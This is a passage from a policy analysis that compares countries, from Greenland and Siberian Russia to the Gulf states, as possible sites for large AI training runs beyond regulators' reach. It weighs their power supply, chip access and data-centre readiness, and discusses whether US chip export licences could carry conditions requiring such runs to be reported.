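Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark but is outside the EU and the EEA, so the AI Act will not apply there even after Norway and Iceland adopt it. This matters little for now because Greenland has no national grid, and its largest dam, near the capital Nuuk, produces about 45 MW for the town. Investors have proposed far bigger dams and data centres, but these would take years to build.

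Siberia has cheap hydropower and coal power, a cold climate and big cryptocurrency mining sites, such as those at Bratsk. Russia banned mining in southern Irkutsk in 2025 because the region was running short of electricity. American chips cannot be legally exported to Russia, and smugglers would have trouble supplying 25,000 of them to one building unnoticed. Other governments could not persuade Russia to inspect anything, so if it obtained the chips, it would be the hardest country in this group to oversee.

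None of the countries below is known to require anyone to report a large training run.

| Country | Power in the worst season | Price per kilowatt-hour | Operational AI site of 25 MW | Access to chips | Network links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | passes, with new plants for the first gigawatt | about 5 cents or more | provisional pass | approved buyers exempt from licences | pass, many cables |
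| Saudi Arabia | provisional pass | about 5 cents for industry | not shown, likely in 2027 | passes, by licence | pass, two coasts |
| Ethiopia | uncertain, much already committed | about 3 cents for miners | none known | uncertain | landlocked, several routes |
| Laos | fails in the dry season | no data-centre tariff known | none known | licence needed, no evidence of arrivals | landlocked |
| Bhutan | fails in winter | no data-centre tariff known | none known | no general licence known | depends on India |
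| Argentina | depends on the site | depends on the site | none known | no general licence | good on the coast |
| Armenia | not shown | not cheap | none, 15 MW running | passes, by licence | landlocked, through Georgia and Iran |
| Trinidad and Tobago | depends on gas supply | low, current rate unchecked | none | no general licence known | several cables |
| Greenland | fails at present | not cheap | none | no general licence known | two undersea routes |
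| Siberian Russia | fails in southern Irkutsk | low | none known with suitable chips | fails | long land routes |

### Chips in return for conditions

The countries in this table with the least oversight mostly lack chips and suitable buildings. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Armenia have chips, which they got through American licences or approvals. Kazakhstan also has a licence for 45,000 chips but has yet to install them.

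The pattern is less reassuring because it results partly from American policy. Malaysia had plenty of chips and very loose oversight until last month, when the United States extended the licence requirement to Malaysia. Norway has chips and no special conditions. A future administration could exempt more buyers, as this one exempted the UAE after it supported the United States in the war with Iran.

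The public conditions also don't protect against a dangerous training run by a tenant from an unrestricted country. The unpublished reporting requirements might cover such a run. An overseer should ask the Commerce Department whether they do before counting either Gulf state as supervised.

The bureau could settle the matter for G42 by April. If the company applies to keep its approval, the bureau can judge the request case by case, and could require G42 to report any customer who uses enough computing for a large training run. The bureau could set the same condition for Humain the next time it asks for chips.
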